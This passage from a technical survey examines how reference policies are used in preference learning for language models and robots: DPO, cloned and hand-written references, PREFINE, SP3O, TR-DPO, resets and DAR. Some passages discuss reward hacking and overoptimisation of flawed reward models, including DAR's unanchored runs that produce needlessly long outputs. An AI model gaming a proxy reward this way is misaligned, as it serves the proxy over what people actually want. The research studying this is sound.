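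Two episodes that both fail score zero, so the program cannot rank them. If a fifth of attempts succeed, 64% of randomly chosen pairs consist of two failures. A person watching two failures could still prefer the one in which the gripper got close to the block. The automatic labels are consistent and easy to produce, but they contain less information about partial progress than a person's labels would, and none about anything the task reward leaves out.

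Singh and colleagues used about 10,000 comparisons for each task, while the human datasets for walking and hopping robots in the previous section had 100 or 500. With only a few hundred comparisons, most subgoals would not appear in any of them. The shortfall would not help with those missing subgoals because, like DPO's reference, it enters the loss only through recorded pairs. Collecting new attempts during training, as in PPL's online runs, reduces this problem. Singh and colleagues leave open how well DIPPER handles unfamiliar states and actions compared with a method that learns a reward model.

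Human labels would also expose a difference between what a robot can do and what people want it to do. Suppose the shortest path to the microwave passes through a row of glasses. If the lower policy can follow that path perfectly, the path's shortfall is zero and the implied reference gives it as much probability as any other path. A reference policy trained on careful human demonstrations would give it a low probability even before anyone had labelled paths that break glasses as bad.

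## Building a reference policy from demonstrations or an existing controller

Behaviour cloning can turn careful demonstrations into a reference policy. The policy can only be as good as the behaviour it imitates, so the choice of demonstrations matters.

### Imitating the preferred responses

When no SFT model is available, the standard DPO recipe is to train the reference on the preferred responses alone. The first DPO experiments did this for a dataset of 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown language model. DPO's log ratios are meant to measure how far the policy has moved from the model that produced the pairs. An off-the-shelf model may give those responses very low probabilities for reasons unrelated to quality, such as their format, and training it on the preferred responses reduces this mismatch. Only DPO improved on the preferred responses in the test set in those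 experiments, as judged by GPT-4.

The winning responses in preference pairs are a biased sample of the original model's output. Suppose each pair consists of two independent samples from that model. A response's share among the winners is then its original share multiplied by twice its chance of beating a random sample. A response that wins 80% of the time becomes 1.6 times as common, and one that wins 20% of the time becomes 0.4 times as common. Fitting a reference to the winners therefore multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by 4, a log-ratio increase of 1.4 nats, before preference training begins.

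DPO then adds the preference a second time. An 80% preference corresponds to a margin of 14 nats at β = 0.1, so an extra 1.4 nats hardly matters, but at β = 1 the margin is only 1.4 nats and the bias is as large as the preference. If DPO later uses the same pairs, the reference may also have memorised the winners, which makes the original model seem to favour them more than it did.

### A cloned reference for insurance decisions

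Imitating all the recorded behaviour, as the KL variant of CPL does, avoids this bias but also copies the mistakes. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) takes this approach. Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a medical procedure before it agrees to pay. The paper's program receives a request, retrieves passages from the coverage rules one at a time and decides when to stop.

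The collection has 186 passages covering ten procedures. At each step, the program retrieves one of ten candidate passages or stops, for at most 20 steps. A rule-based checker then decides the request from the retrieved passages alone. The reward is 1 if this decision matches the one based on the full collection and -1 if it doesn't, minus 0.1 for each retrieval.

Sharifullin and colleagues trained the reference for 200 epochs on 2,000 episodes (8,352 decisions) from simple strategies, such as always retrieving three or five passages, and then froze it. Its loss fell from 2.38 to 0.88. A uniform choice among the eleven actions has a loss of log 11, or 2.40, so the network started out almost random. By the end, it gave the recorded action a typical probability of 0.41.

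Sharifullin and colleagues warn that a near-random reference makes the KL constraint uninformative and harms DPO training. The claim about the constraint follows from the mathematics, since DPO with a uniform reference is a reference-free loss. However, they report no run with an undertrained reference, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Each preference pair consisted of two actions taken at the same step of different episodes, with the action from the higher-return episode preferred. These actions usually come from different states, so DPO's normalisers don't cancel. An action can therefore be preferred merely because its episode had an easier request. Comparing whole episodes worked worse, because the recorded episodes had 3 to 8 steps and the resulting policy could not handle longer ones.

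| Method | Correct decisions | Average return | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.0% | −0.12 | 10.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 92.0% | −1.06 | 20.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 92.0% | −1.06 | 20.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 62.5% | +0.01 | 3.4 |
| Always retrieving five passages | 62.0% | −0.26 | 6.0 |

DPO matched the accuracy of behaviour cloning in about half the steps. The cloned policy always used all 20 steps, although the recorded episodes average about four. Sharifullin and colleagues attribute this to exhaustive retrieval in the data, but a likelier cause is that the program always takes the most probable action, as they describe for implicit Q-learning. Stopping happens once per episode, so it makes up about a quarter of the recorded decisions. If some retrieval action is slightly more probable than stopping in every state, the program never chooses to stop.

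A small change in the probabilities is then enough to make it stop. The DPO loss ended at 0.35. At β = 3, a pair with that loss has a margin of 0.29 nats over the reference, so training has raised the odds of the winner relative to the loser by only about a third.

Accuracy rose from 79.5% at β = 0.5 to 85.5% at β = 1 and 92.0% at β = 3. Sharifullin and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger regularisation towards the reference, but they also increased training from 500 epochs to 1,000 and 2,000, which could equally explain it. All the requests were synthetic, and the policy has not yet been tested on real insurance cases.

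### Hand-written controllers

In robotics, the reference can also be a controller written by engineers. Such controllers exist for many tasks and work reliably, though not optimally, without any training data. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) uses one that steers a mobile robot towards a goal and away from obstacles, and another that moves an arm's gripper in a straight line to a target. The robots learned from a task reward, not human preferences, but the question of how closely to follow the reference is the same.

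A hand-written controller gives a single command in each state, so any policy that spreads its probability over a range of commands has infinite KL divergence from it. Rana and colleagues therefore ran the controller many times on inputs with simulated sensor noise and fitted a normal distribution to its commands. They also set a minimum standard deviation, which usually applied, so the width of the reference was mostly their own choice.

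Learning with a KL penalty towards this distribution improved on the hand-written controller by 21% in navigation but failed completely in the reaching task. The robot trained with the penalty had relatively few collisions but stayed too close to the controller's path to find a better one. Bayesian controller fusion, the paper's own method, improved on the controller by 116% in navigation and 282% in reaching.

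One method multiplies the action distributions of the controller and the learned policy, and draws each command from the product. The narrower distribution has more influence. If the controller's distribution has a mean speed of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the policy's has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean of the product is 0.32. The policy's standard deviation is determined by ten separately trained copies of it. The copies disagree in unfamiliar states, so the controller has more influence there, and this influence fades as the copies learn. A KL penalty with a fixed β keeps pulling the policy back toward the reference, even where the policy has found better actions.

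The controller's standard deviation needed tuning. In navigation, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while much smaller or larger ones prevented learning. A random controller gave no benefit. A controller that drove straight at the goal without avoiding obstacles was unsafe to follow but still helped the robot learn, so a reference can be useful for learning even if it can't do the whole task.

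### Making a capable controller safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a controller that earns a high reward but often breaks safety limits. The goal is to remove the violations while keeping the reward. In the experiments, the reference policy is cloned from the high-reward trajectories in a public dataset, regardless of how unsafe they were. The preference data are only 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones.

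PREFINE builds its own preference pairs by matching the recorded action in each state with an alternative from the current policy. The recorded action is the winner if it comes from a safe trajectory and the loser if it comes from an unsafe one. Both actions belong to the same state, so the DPO loss applies directly. For steps in safe trajectories, the loss also includes an imitation term, −λ log π_θ(a|s), which raises the probability of the recorded action a.

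Nobody checks whether the proposed action is really better or worse than the recorded one. Early in training, this matters less than it might seem. All pairs then have nearly the same weight, and the updates for the proposed actions average to zero, because

Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a|s) = 0

The remaining objective pushes the policy towards recorded safe actions and away from recorded unsafe ones. The push away is risky because many steps in an unsafe trajectory may be harmless or even necessary for the task.

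The table averages the results that Verma and colleagues report for 12 simulated tasks. Reward and cost are normalised, and a cost below 1 counts as safe. SafeDICE is an imitation method that trains a policy to match the distribution of safe behaviour.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Cloning the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
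| Preference learning without imitation | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE has the highest reward and the lowest cost of the methods designed for safety. On one task it trained in about 1.5 hours, while SafeDICE took more than 10. But the claim that it maintains the original performance is too strong, because average reward fell by a quarter. Reward stayed at 0.93 on AntVelocity but fell from 0.95 to 0.41 on BallRun. Some loss of reward is probably unavoidable, because in several tasks the robot earns reward by moving fast and incurs cost by exceeding a speed limit.

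When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term, the cost fell further, but the reward dropped sharply within 10,000 training steps. The loss still included the frozen reference, so the log ratios against it were not enough on their own to preserve the controller's abilities.

### Learning from rejected behaviour alone

A rejected action shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, show how a reference policy can supply the missing part. Their method needs no pairs, only responses with a label of accepted or rejected, and it maximises

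α E_accepted[ log π_θ(y|x) ] − (1 − α) E_rejected[ log π_θ(y|x) ] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The three terms raise the probability of accepted responses, lower the probability of rejected ones, and keep the policy near the reference. α sets the balance between accepted and rejected labels.

The derivation starts from a target: the reference policy with its failures filtered out. Let f(y) be the chance that response y fails. The target distribution is proportional to π_ref(y)(1 − f(y)), and the policy learns to imitate it by maximising the average of log π_θ over that distribution. Apart from a constant factor, this average is

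E_ref[ log π_θ(y) ] − E_ref[ f(y) log π_θ(y) ]

The first part equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) plus a constant, so the reference term comes directly from the definition of the target. The second part lowers the probability of failures.

Suppose the reference gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first always fails. The target policy then gives them probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without the reference term, every policy that avoids the first action would do equally well, including one that always takes an action the reference would never take. Continuous commands could also drift without limit, as they can under CPL's original loss.

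The derivation also determines β, which is exactly 1/F when α = 0 and a fraction F of the reference's samples are rejected. In most of their experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues rejected the worse two of every four samples and so used β = 2. On simulated control tasks, learning from rejections alone worked only with β above about 1, while learning from accepted actions alone worked at every value from 0 to 2. DPO with normally distributed actions needed β = 20 and learned slowly.

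This KL divergence averages over the reference policy's behaviour, so recordings of that behaviour can replace a reference network. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on a robot stacking task with 140,000 recorded episodes. They used a learned value function to label the actions in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected, and applied an imitation term to all 140,000.

| Training signal | Average reward |
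|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions | 27 |
| Accepted actions and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Adding the rejected actions tripled the reward from imitation, which suggests that bad episodes held the cloned policy back. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make this effect strong and expect it may be weaker in more natural data. Like CPO's likelihood term, this direction of the divergence only weakly penalises behaviour very rare under the reference.

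### Keeping the reference data without a reference policy

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* makes the same substitution for language models. Its method, Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO), maximises

π_θ(y_w|x) / ( π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x) ) + β E_data[ log π_θ(y|x) ]

The first term is the probability that the policy produces the winner, given that it produces one of the two responses. The second term continues supervised fine-tuning on the data that would have produced the reference policy. A similar term can continue training on the pretraining text.

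The first term can't exceed 1, so a pair has little further effect on training once the policy clearly favours the winner. But the term also has almost no gradient when the policy clearly favours the loser. If the loser's log probability is 20 nats higher than the winner's, the weight on the update is about two in a billion. MPO therefore starts with the usual logarithmic loss and switches to this one later.

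In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on mathematics and then trained it on dialogue preferences, which have little to do with mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is closer to the subject of the preferences than mathematics is.

| | Before | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
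| Competition mathematics | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 48.5 |

With MPO, the model largely kept its mathematical ability and learned the preferences almost as well as with DPO. However, MPO continued to train the model on mathematics data during preference training, and DPO did not. This would explain why the model's accuracy on the easier test ended above its starting level with MPO. The comparison doesn't show whether DPO would do as well with the same extra training. The paper also warns that the model may overfit the data it is repeatedly trained on.

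A dataset preserves only the abilities it covers, but a reference policy can also score answers to prompts missing from the fine-tuning data.

### Pretrained robot policies

Some robots now have a reference policy comparable to a language model's SFT model. A diffusion policy learns from demonstrations to turn random noise into motor commands over several denoising steps. It can learn more than one way of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Many of these models use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that moves noise towards a command along a learned velocity field.

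Preference losses need the probability of an action, which these models do not output directly. Calculating it exactly takes too much computation during training (*FlowCPO*, 2026). Diffusion-DPO, a common substitute, uses the model's training error instead. Training adds known noise to a recorded action and measures how far the network's prediction is from that noise. A small error suggests that the action is probable under the model, so the reference's error minus the policy's error can replace the log ratio of policy to reference.

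Suppose the policy's error is 0.40 on the winner and 0.55 on the loser, while the reference's error is 0.50 on both. Subtracting the policy's error from the reference's gives replacement log ratios of 0.10 and −0.05 before scaling, so the policy has moved towards the winner. *FlowPRO* (2026) applies this idea to vision-language-action models and, like PREFINE, adds an imitation term for preferred actions. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) uses a similar approximation in reinforcement learning. The errors correspond to lower bounds on the log probabilities, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true log ratio.

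Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, avoid the approximation by treating each denoising step as an action. Every step draws from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, so its log ratio is easy to compute. For a path of K steps from noise a^K to command a⁰, the total is

Σ_k log( p_θ(a^(k−1) | a^k, s) / p_ref(a^(k−1) | a^k, s) )

This is exact for the path, but it needs a record of the intermediate steps, which human demonstrations do not have. The KL divergence between paths is at least as large as the divergence between the final commands, so the penalty may discourage a new route to the same command. Flow matching normally adds no noise after the start, so its steps have no such probabilities. *ReinFlow* (2025) adds a little learned noise at each step, which makes the log probability of the path exact even with very few steps.

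Vatsa and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks. In each, they chose one of the ways the pretrained policy already did the task, such as passing obstacles on the left, and labelled as winners the trajectories that used it. The table gives percentages before and after training with correct labels.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Preferred way before | Preferred way after |
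|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 78.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 | 88.0 |
| Pushing blocks | 57.7 | 52.6 | 19.6 | 68.2 |
| Sorting blocks | 82.0 | 83.9 | 22.8 | 38.2 |
| Aligning a box | 5.0 | 12.0 | 81.7 | 90.0 |
| Stacking blocks | 23.0 | 28.8 | 26.1 | 51.7 |

The policies showed the preferred behaviour more often on every task, and success fell only on the pushing task. In the obstacle task, a β of 1 kept the robot repeating its old behaviour, a very small β made its movements rough enough to cause collisions, and 0.1 worked best.

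The method can also ignore a chosen share of the labels as probable mistakes. It still reached 84% success on the obstacle task with 30% of the labels reversed. However, for that task and for pushing, Vatsa and colleagues set the share based on the true rate of reversed labels, which a developer would not know.

They also compared other losses on the obstacle task. With correct labels, the reference-free SimPO cut success from 78% to 43%, but CPO, which is also reference-free but imitates the winners, kept it at 76%. IPO, which uses a reference, reached only 65%. On this task, then, a reference was neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve the robot's competence, and imitating the winners largely served the same purpose.

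Some vision-language-action models output commands as tokens, so the probabilities of those commands are as easy to compute as a language model's. But a wrong token may stand for a joint angle that is off by one degree or by ninety, and its probability doesn't reflect the difference. A robot that has knocked over a cup also can't go back and try another action from the same state. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses both problems by reweighting the training examples.

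*PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and applies preferences while the robot is acting. A score F, learned from human interventions, steers each command towards actions that people prefer as the command is being generated. Ideally, the commands would follow the usual KL-regularised optimum with F as the reward, but this steering does not guarantee exact samples from it.

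## Using a recent version of the policy as its own reference

A controller trained from random weights has no pretrained policy or demonstrations to stay close to, but an earlier version of the controller is always available. Many algorithms save a copy of the policy, discourage the policy from moving far from it for a few updates, and then replace it with a newer one. The copy takes the place of an SFT reference in the formulas, often under the same symbol, π_ref, but because it is regularly replaced, it doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point.

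### Anchors and step limiters

A fixed reference limits how far the policy can end up from a trusted starting point, however long training lasts. If the program instead keeps replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy, the reference limits movement between replacements but not total movement. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that the original PPO typically uses the previous version of the policy as its reference, while preference training of language models almost always uses the initial SFT model.

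Standard RLHF combines the two. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes a general objective of this kind, which averages the following over prompts and responses:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ = π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x), where π_old is the recent copy that generated the responses. A measures how much better a response is than expected, and λ is the penalty strength, called β elsewhere. With ε = 0.2, the first term stops growing once a good response becomes 1.2 times as probable as it was under π_old, or a bad response falls to 0.8 times as probable.

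Each time the program replaces π_old, the clipping limit applies to changes from the new version. A response's probability can therefore rise from 1% to 95% in 25 rounds without growing by more than a fifth of its current value in any round. The clipped term doesn't measure the total change, but the KL term does, and it reaches about 4.2 nats if the other responses keep their original relative probabilities. This is why the Pythia summarisers trained with an entropy bonus drifted even under a very tight clipping limit.

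A step limiter is still useful, because samples from π_old are a reliable guide only to policies that behave much like it.

### What repeated resets add up to

Suppose that the reward r stays the same and that each round of training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective before the reference is reset to the current policy. Starting from π_0, the first two rounds give

π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β)
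π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 exp(2r/β)

The normalising constants depend only on the prompt, so they drop out. After k rounds,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp( k r(x, y)/β )

This is the optimum for the original reference with a penalty of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also derives this result. The table applies the formula to the three responses from the first section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and β = 1.

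| Round | A | B | C | KL from the current reference | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | | |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 4.51 |

The four steps sum to 1.3 nats, but the policy ends 4.5 nats from where it began. A developer who monitors only the distance from the current reference would therefore underestimate the total change.

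The original reference, π_0, gradually loses its influence. By the fourth round, the reward-model error needed to make C more likely than A has fallen from 4.2 units to 1.1. In the limit, the policy always gives the highest-reward response that π_0 could produce, and π_0 matters only when responses tie for the highest reward. Losing its influence is a serious problem if π_0 is a good language model and the reward is a flawed proxy, but not for a robot that starts with random movements and learns from accurate labels.

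### SP3O: learning from a snapshot's segments

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) applies this idea to simulated robots. Its method, segment pairwise proximal policy optimisation (SP3O), needs no reward model, critic or demonstrations. In each round, a snapshot of the policy runs ten episodes. The program cuts them into segments of L steps and pairs the segments at random, and evaluators vote on each pair. The policy is then updated several times on these data and becomes the next snapshot.

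The votes give an estimate of how much better one segment is than the other. If 40 of 50 evaluators prefer the first, the estimated difference, D, is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A unanimous vote would make D infinite, so an implementation must cap D.

SP3O assumes that evaluators compare segments by

G = Σ γ^(k−1) r(s_k, a_k) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L)

where the sum covers the first L − 1 steps and the chance of preferring one segment is the logistic function of the difference in G. Q̂ is a rough estimate of the reward that will follow if the snapshot carries on from the last step. The regret model in CPL instead requires evaluators to know how the best possible policy would act. Assmus and colleagues argue that it is easier to extrapolate the behaviour one is watching. Unlike regret, G also includes the luck of a good starting state. Random pairing averages this out, but it makes each comparison noisier.

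The loss for a pair is

L = −min( D Π_k ρ_k¹ ρ_k², D Π_k clip(ρ_k¹) clip(ρ_k²) )

ρ_k¹ = π_θ(a_k¹|s_k¹) / π_ref(a_k¹|s_k¹)
ρ_k² = π_prev(a_k²|s_k²) / π_ref(a_k²|s_k²)

where π_ref is the snapshot, π_prev is the policy before the latest update, and clipping keeps each ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The products of ratios correct for the fact that the snapshot generated both segments. With this correction, the average of D estimates how much better π_θ is than π_prev. Only the first segment's ratios change with θ, so the program uses every pair twice, swapping the segments and reversing the sign of D.

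Assmus and colleagues prove that segments give the right direction for the update, up to a constant factor, when the snapshot and the policy are identical. The snapshot therefore has to be recent, but it can perform poorly, because the loss doesn't favour its behaviour for its own sake. Training can therefore start from a random network.

Clipping applies to each time step separately, so it only loosely limits the weight of a whole segment. A segment of 5 steps can still have a weight of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and a segment of 50 steps can have a weight of about 9,100.

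### Results on simulated robots

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots, each trained for 100 updates with 100 random seeds. Online DPO, one of the baselines, applies DPO to new episodes at every update. P3O uses a clipped pairwise loss like SP3O's but compares whole episodes. ZPG makes a random change to the policy and uses comparisons to decide whether to move in that direction. The paper presents the scores as curves, and the table summarises how the final reward per time step changed as episodes got longer.

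| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the longest episodes, SP3O beat every baseline on all three robots for at least one of its three segment lengths (5, 20 and 50 steps), but testing three lengths gave it three chances to win. The researchers matched the number of time steps in the compared behaviour, but SP3O's labels also reflected later steps that this count leaves out. This is because they set Q̂ to the reward that the robot actually earned after the segment, which a person would have to guess.

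The method also needs millions of labels. With episodes of 1,000 steps, Online DPO compares 45 pairs of episodes per update. The same number of time steps makes 900 pairs of 50-step segments. Each pair receives 50 simulated votes, which adds up to 45,000 votes per update and 4.5 million over the run. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest AI feedback or a learned preference model as alternatives.

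Their theory explains why segment length matters. If evaluators watch N time steps in total and their estimates Q̂ are wrong by at most ν, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) √( L log(2/δ) / N ) + γ^(L−1) ν

Longer segments reduce the influence of the evaluators' guesses, but fewer segments fit into the budget. In an experiment on HalfCheetah with 4,000 seeds, the best segment length increased with the budget.

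In another test, the researchers replaced clipping with a KL penalty towards the snapshot. The penalty did worse than clipping on Ant and HalfCheetah and about as well on Swimmer. Using neither gave the same pattern. Because the penalty and clipping used the same snapshot, this experiment compares two ways of limiting the size of each policy update. It doesn't show whether anchoring the policy to a good controller would have helped.

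Assmus and colleagues did find an anchor useful when they trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. The current policy still generated the data, but they kept the original model as π_ref throughout, which gave SP3O, P3O and Online DPO a better trade-off between toxicity and KL divergence from the original. That measure favours an anchor because it penalises distance from the original model. A reference acts as an anchor when it stays fixed, whether the loss uses a KL penalty or clipping. With clipping, the loss gives no incentive to move the policy beyond a set range around the original model.

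### Updating the reference during DPO

A language model has a good reference policy, so replacing it needs a stronger justification. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, observe that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and raises the probability of responses outside the data. They suspect that this becomes hard to reverse once the margin is wide, because the loss is then nearly flat. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns each pair's weight in the gradient to one half.

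TR-DPO has two versions. The hard version copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The soft version updates the reference after every step by averaging its parameters with the policy's, giving the policy a share α. At α = 0.6, about 6% of the old reference remains after three steps. The reference then follows the policy so closely that every pair's weight stays near one half, and training keeps pushing the two responses' probabilities apart at an almost constant rate.

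Resets also change the margin that the policy is trained to reach. At β = 0.1, an 80% preference corresponds to a margin of 14 nats over the reference, and after each reset the policy is trained to add another 14. The final margin then depends on the number of resets as well as on how strongly people prefer the winner.

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with DPO on dialogue and Reddit summaries, using three sizes of Pythia model and GPT-4 as the judge. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of 12 comparisons. Its best summarisation result was 49.4% wins to 41.0% losses, a difference of about two standard errors with 500 samples. With the largest model, both versions of TR-DPO lost slightly more often than they won on summaries.

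The gains were larger on AlpacaEval 2. For a Llama 3 model that started from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the length-adjusted score was 18.2 with DPO, 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. However, the 18.2 came from Meng and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues later reached 24.3 with DPO on a similar model, so better tuning might account for much of the difference.

To test whether updating the reference merely weakens the constraint, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β and plotted quality against KL divergence from the SFT model. DPO and TR-DPO were equally good at small divergences, but as divergence grew, DPO's quality fell earlier and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. They conclude that lowering β is not enough to match TR-DPO. GPT-4 rated the quality of answers to 150 provocative prompts, so this evidence covers a narrow range of behaviour.

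### Why resets can beat a smaller β

Ackermann and colleagues tested the same question with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, and reset the reference of its KL penalty every 200 steps. A separate gold reward model provided the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments. The table shows the percentage of each policy's summaries that the gold model scored higher than the human-written ones.

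| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets greatly improved GRPO for three of the four models, but made little difference to DPO. According to the formula, five rounds at β = 0.3 should give the same policy as a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, runs with these settings had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed β tested matched the resets. Dividing β by the round number while keeping the original reference helped, but less than the resets did.

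The formula describes only where training would end if every round reached its optimum, so an explanation has to come from what happens during training. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. If training continued after the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the policy had settled on a flat maximum, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. The next round then began in a region where the reward model was reliable, and the new reference kept the policy near that region, which a smaller β with the original reference would not do.

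Flatness should matter because true quality rarely changes abruptly between similar responses. If two similar responses differ in true reward by at most 0.5 but their reward model scores differ by more than 3, the reward model mispredicts how often people would prefer one to the other. By the paper's bound, the extra Bradley-Terry loss is at least 2(σ(3) − σ(0.5))², or about 0.22, times the share of such pairs among the policy's responses. A flat maximum limits how common these pairs can be.

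The proof assumes that actions are continuous and drawn from a normal distribution with fixed covariance, and that the true reward changes smoothly. These conditions, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also lists, fit a robot arm better than a language model. For text, the argument depends on the experiments, in which the gradient's size, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error fell together.

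If the benefit comes from small gradients, training can encourage them directly. Gradient regularisation computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. The researchers compared this method with the alternatives on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using GPT-4.1 nano to supply the preferences and judge the results.

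| Win rate, % | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets had no consistent advantage over a fixed reference here, so their success on summaries may not generalise. Gradient regularisation did best at every size, and it uses no reference policy. It could still fail if a reward model had a broad region of wrong but stable scores, since training would push the policy towards that region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't observe such a failure.

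### Penalising distance from both policies

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the original policy, π_0, and add the current one, π_t. Each update maximises

E[A(x, y)] − β [ α KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

where A is the reward minus the average reward for the prompt, and α between 0 and 1 divides the penalty between the two policies. The optimum is

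π*(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)^α π_t(y|x)^(1−α) exp(A(x, y)/β)

The two penalties are therefore equivalent to one penalty towards a blend of both policies. If every update reached its optimum and the reward stayed the same, then, apart from constants for each prompt,

log π_{t+1} = α log π_0 + (1 − α) log π_t + r/β

Setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t shows where this process stops:

log π = log π_0 + r/(αβ)

In the long run, the method behaves like a fixed reference with a penalty of αβ, while β controls the size of each step. A developer can therefore keep each step small and still allow a large total change. Setting α = 1 recovers the usual fixed reference, while at α = 0 the process never stops, as with endless resets.

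Dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), an algorithm by He and colleagues, turns this into weighted imitation. The policy generates responses and learns to repeat each one with weight (π_0/π_t)^α exp(A/β), up to a cap. At α = 0.1, a response that has become 100 times as likely as it was under π_0 gets 63% of the weight it would otherwise have.

In tests on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, DAR's answers beat the starting model's 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. With a newer model and judge, DAR won 82.6% of the time and the best alternative won 76.7%. Part of the gain comes from the imitation loss, but adding the second penalty to ordinary PPO also raised its win rate on the helpfulness task from 80.9% to 90.4%.

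Lowering α improved the results until α reached 0, which removed the anchor. The model then wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them lacked an end-of-sequence token. He et al. call this reward hacking. The result is good evidence that a step limiter can't replace an anchor when the reward comes from a fallible judge, and that even a weak anchor helps.

Their claim that DAR also achieves more reward for a given KL divergence is less secure. They measure the other methods' divergence from the original policy, but for DAR they use the blended penalty, which is mostly distance from the current policy when α is small. That distance can be small even when the policy has moved a long way from the start, as in the table of resets.

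### Removing the fixed reference from reasoning training

Answers to mathematics and programming tasks can often be checked automatically. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two 2025 recipes for training reasoning models on such tasks, drop GRPO's KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also removed it, to let the models move further from their starting points, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

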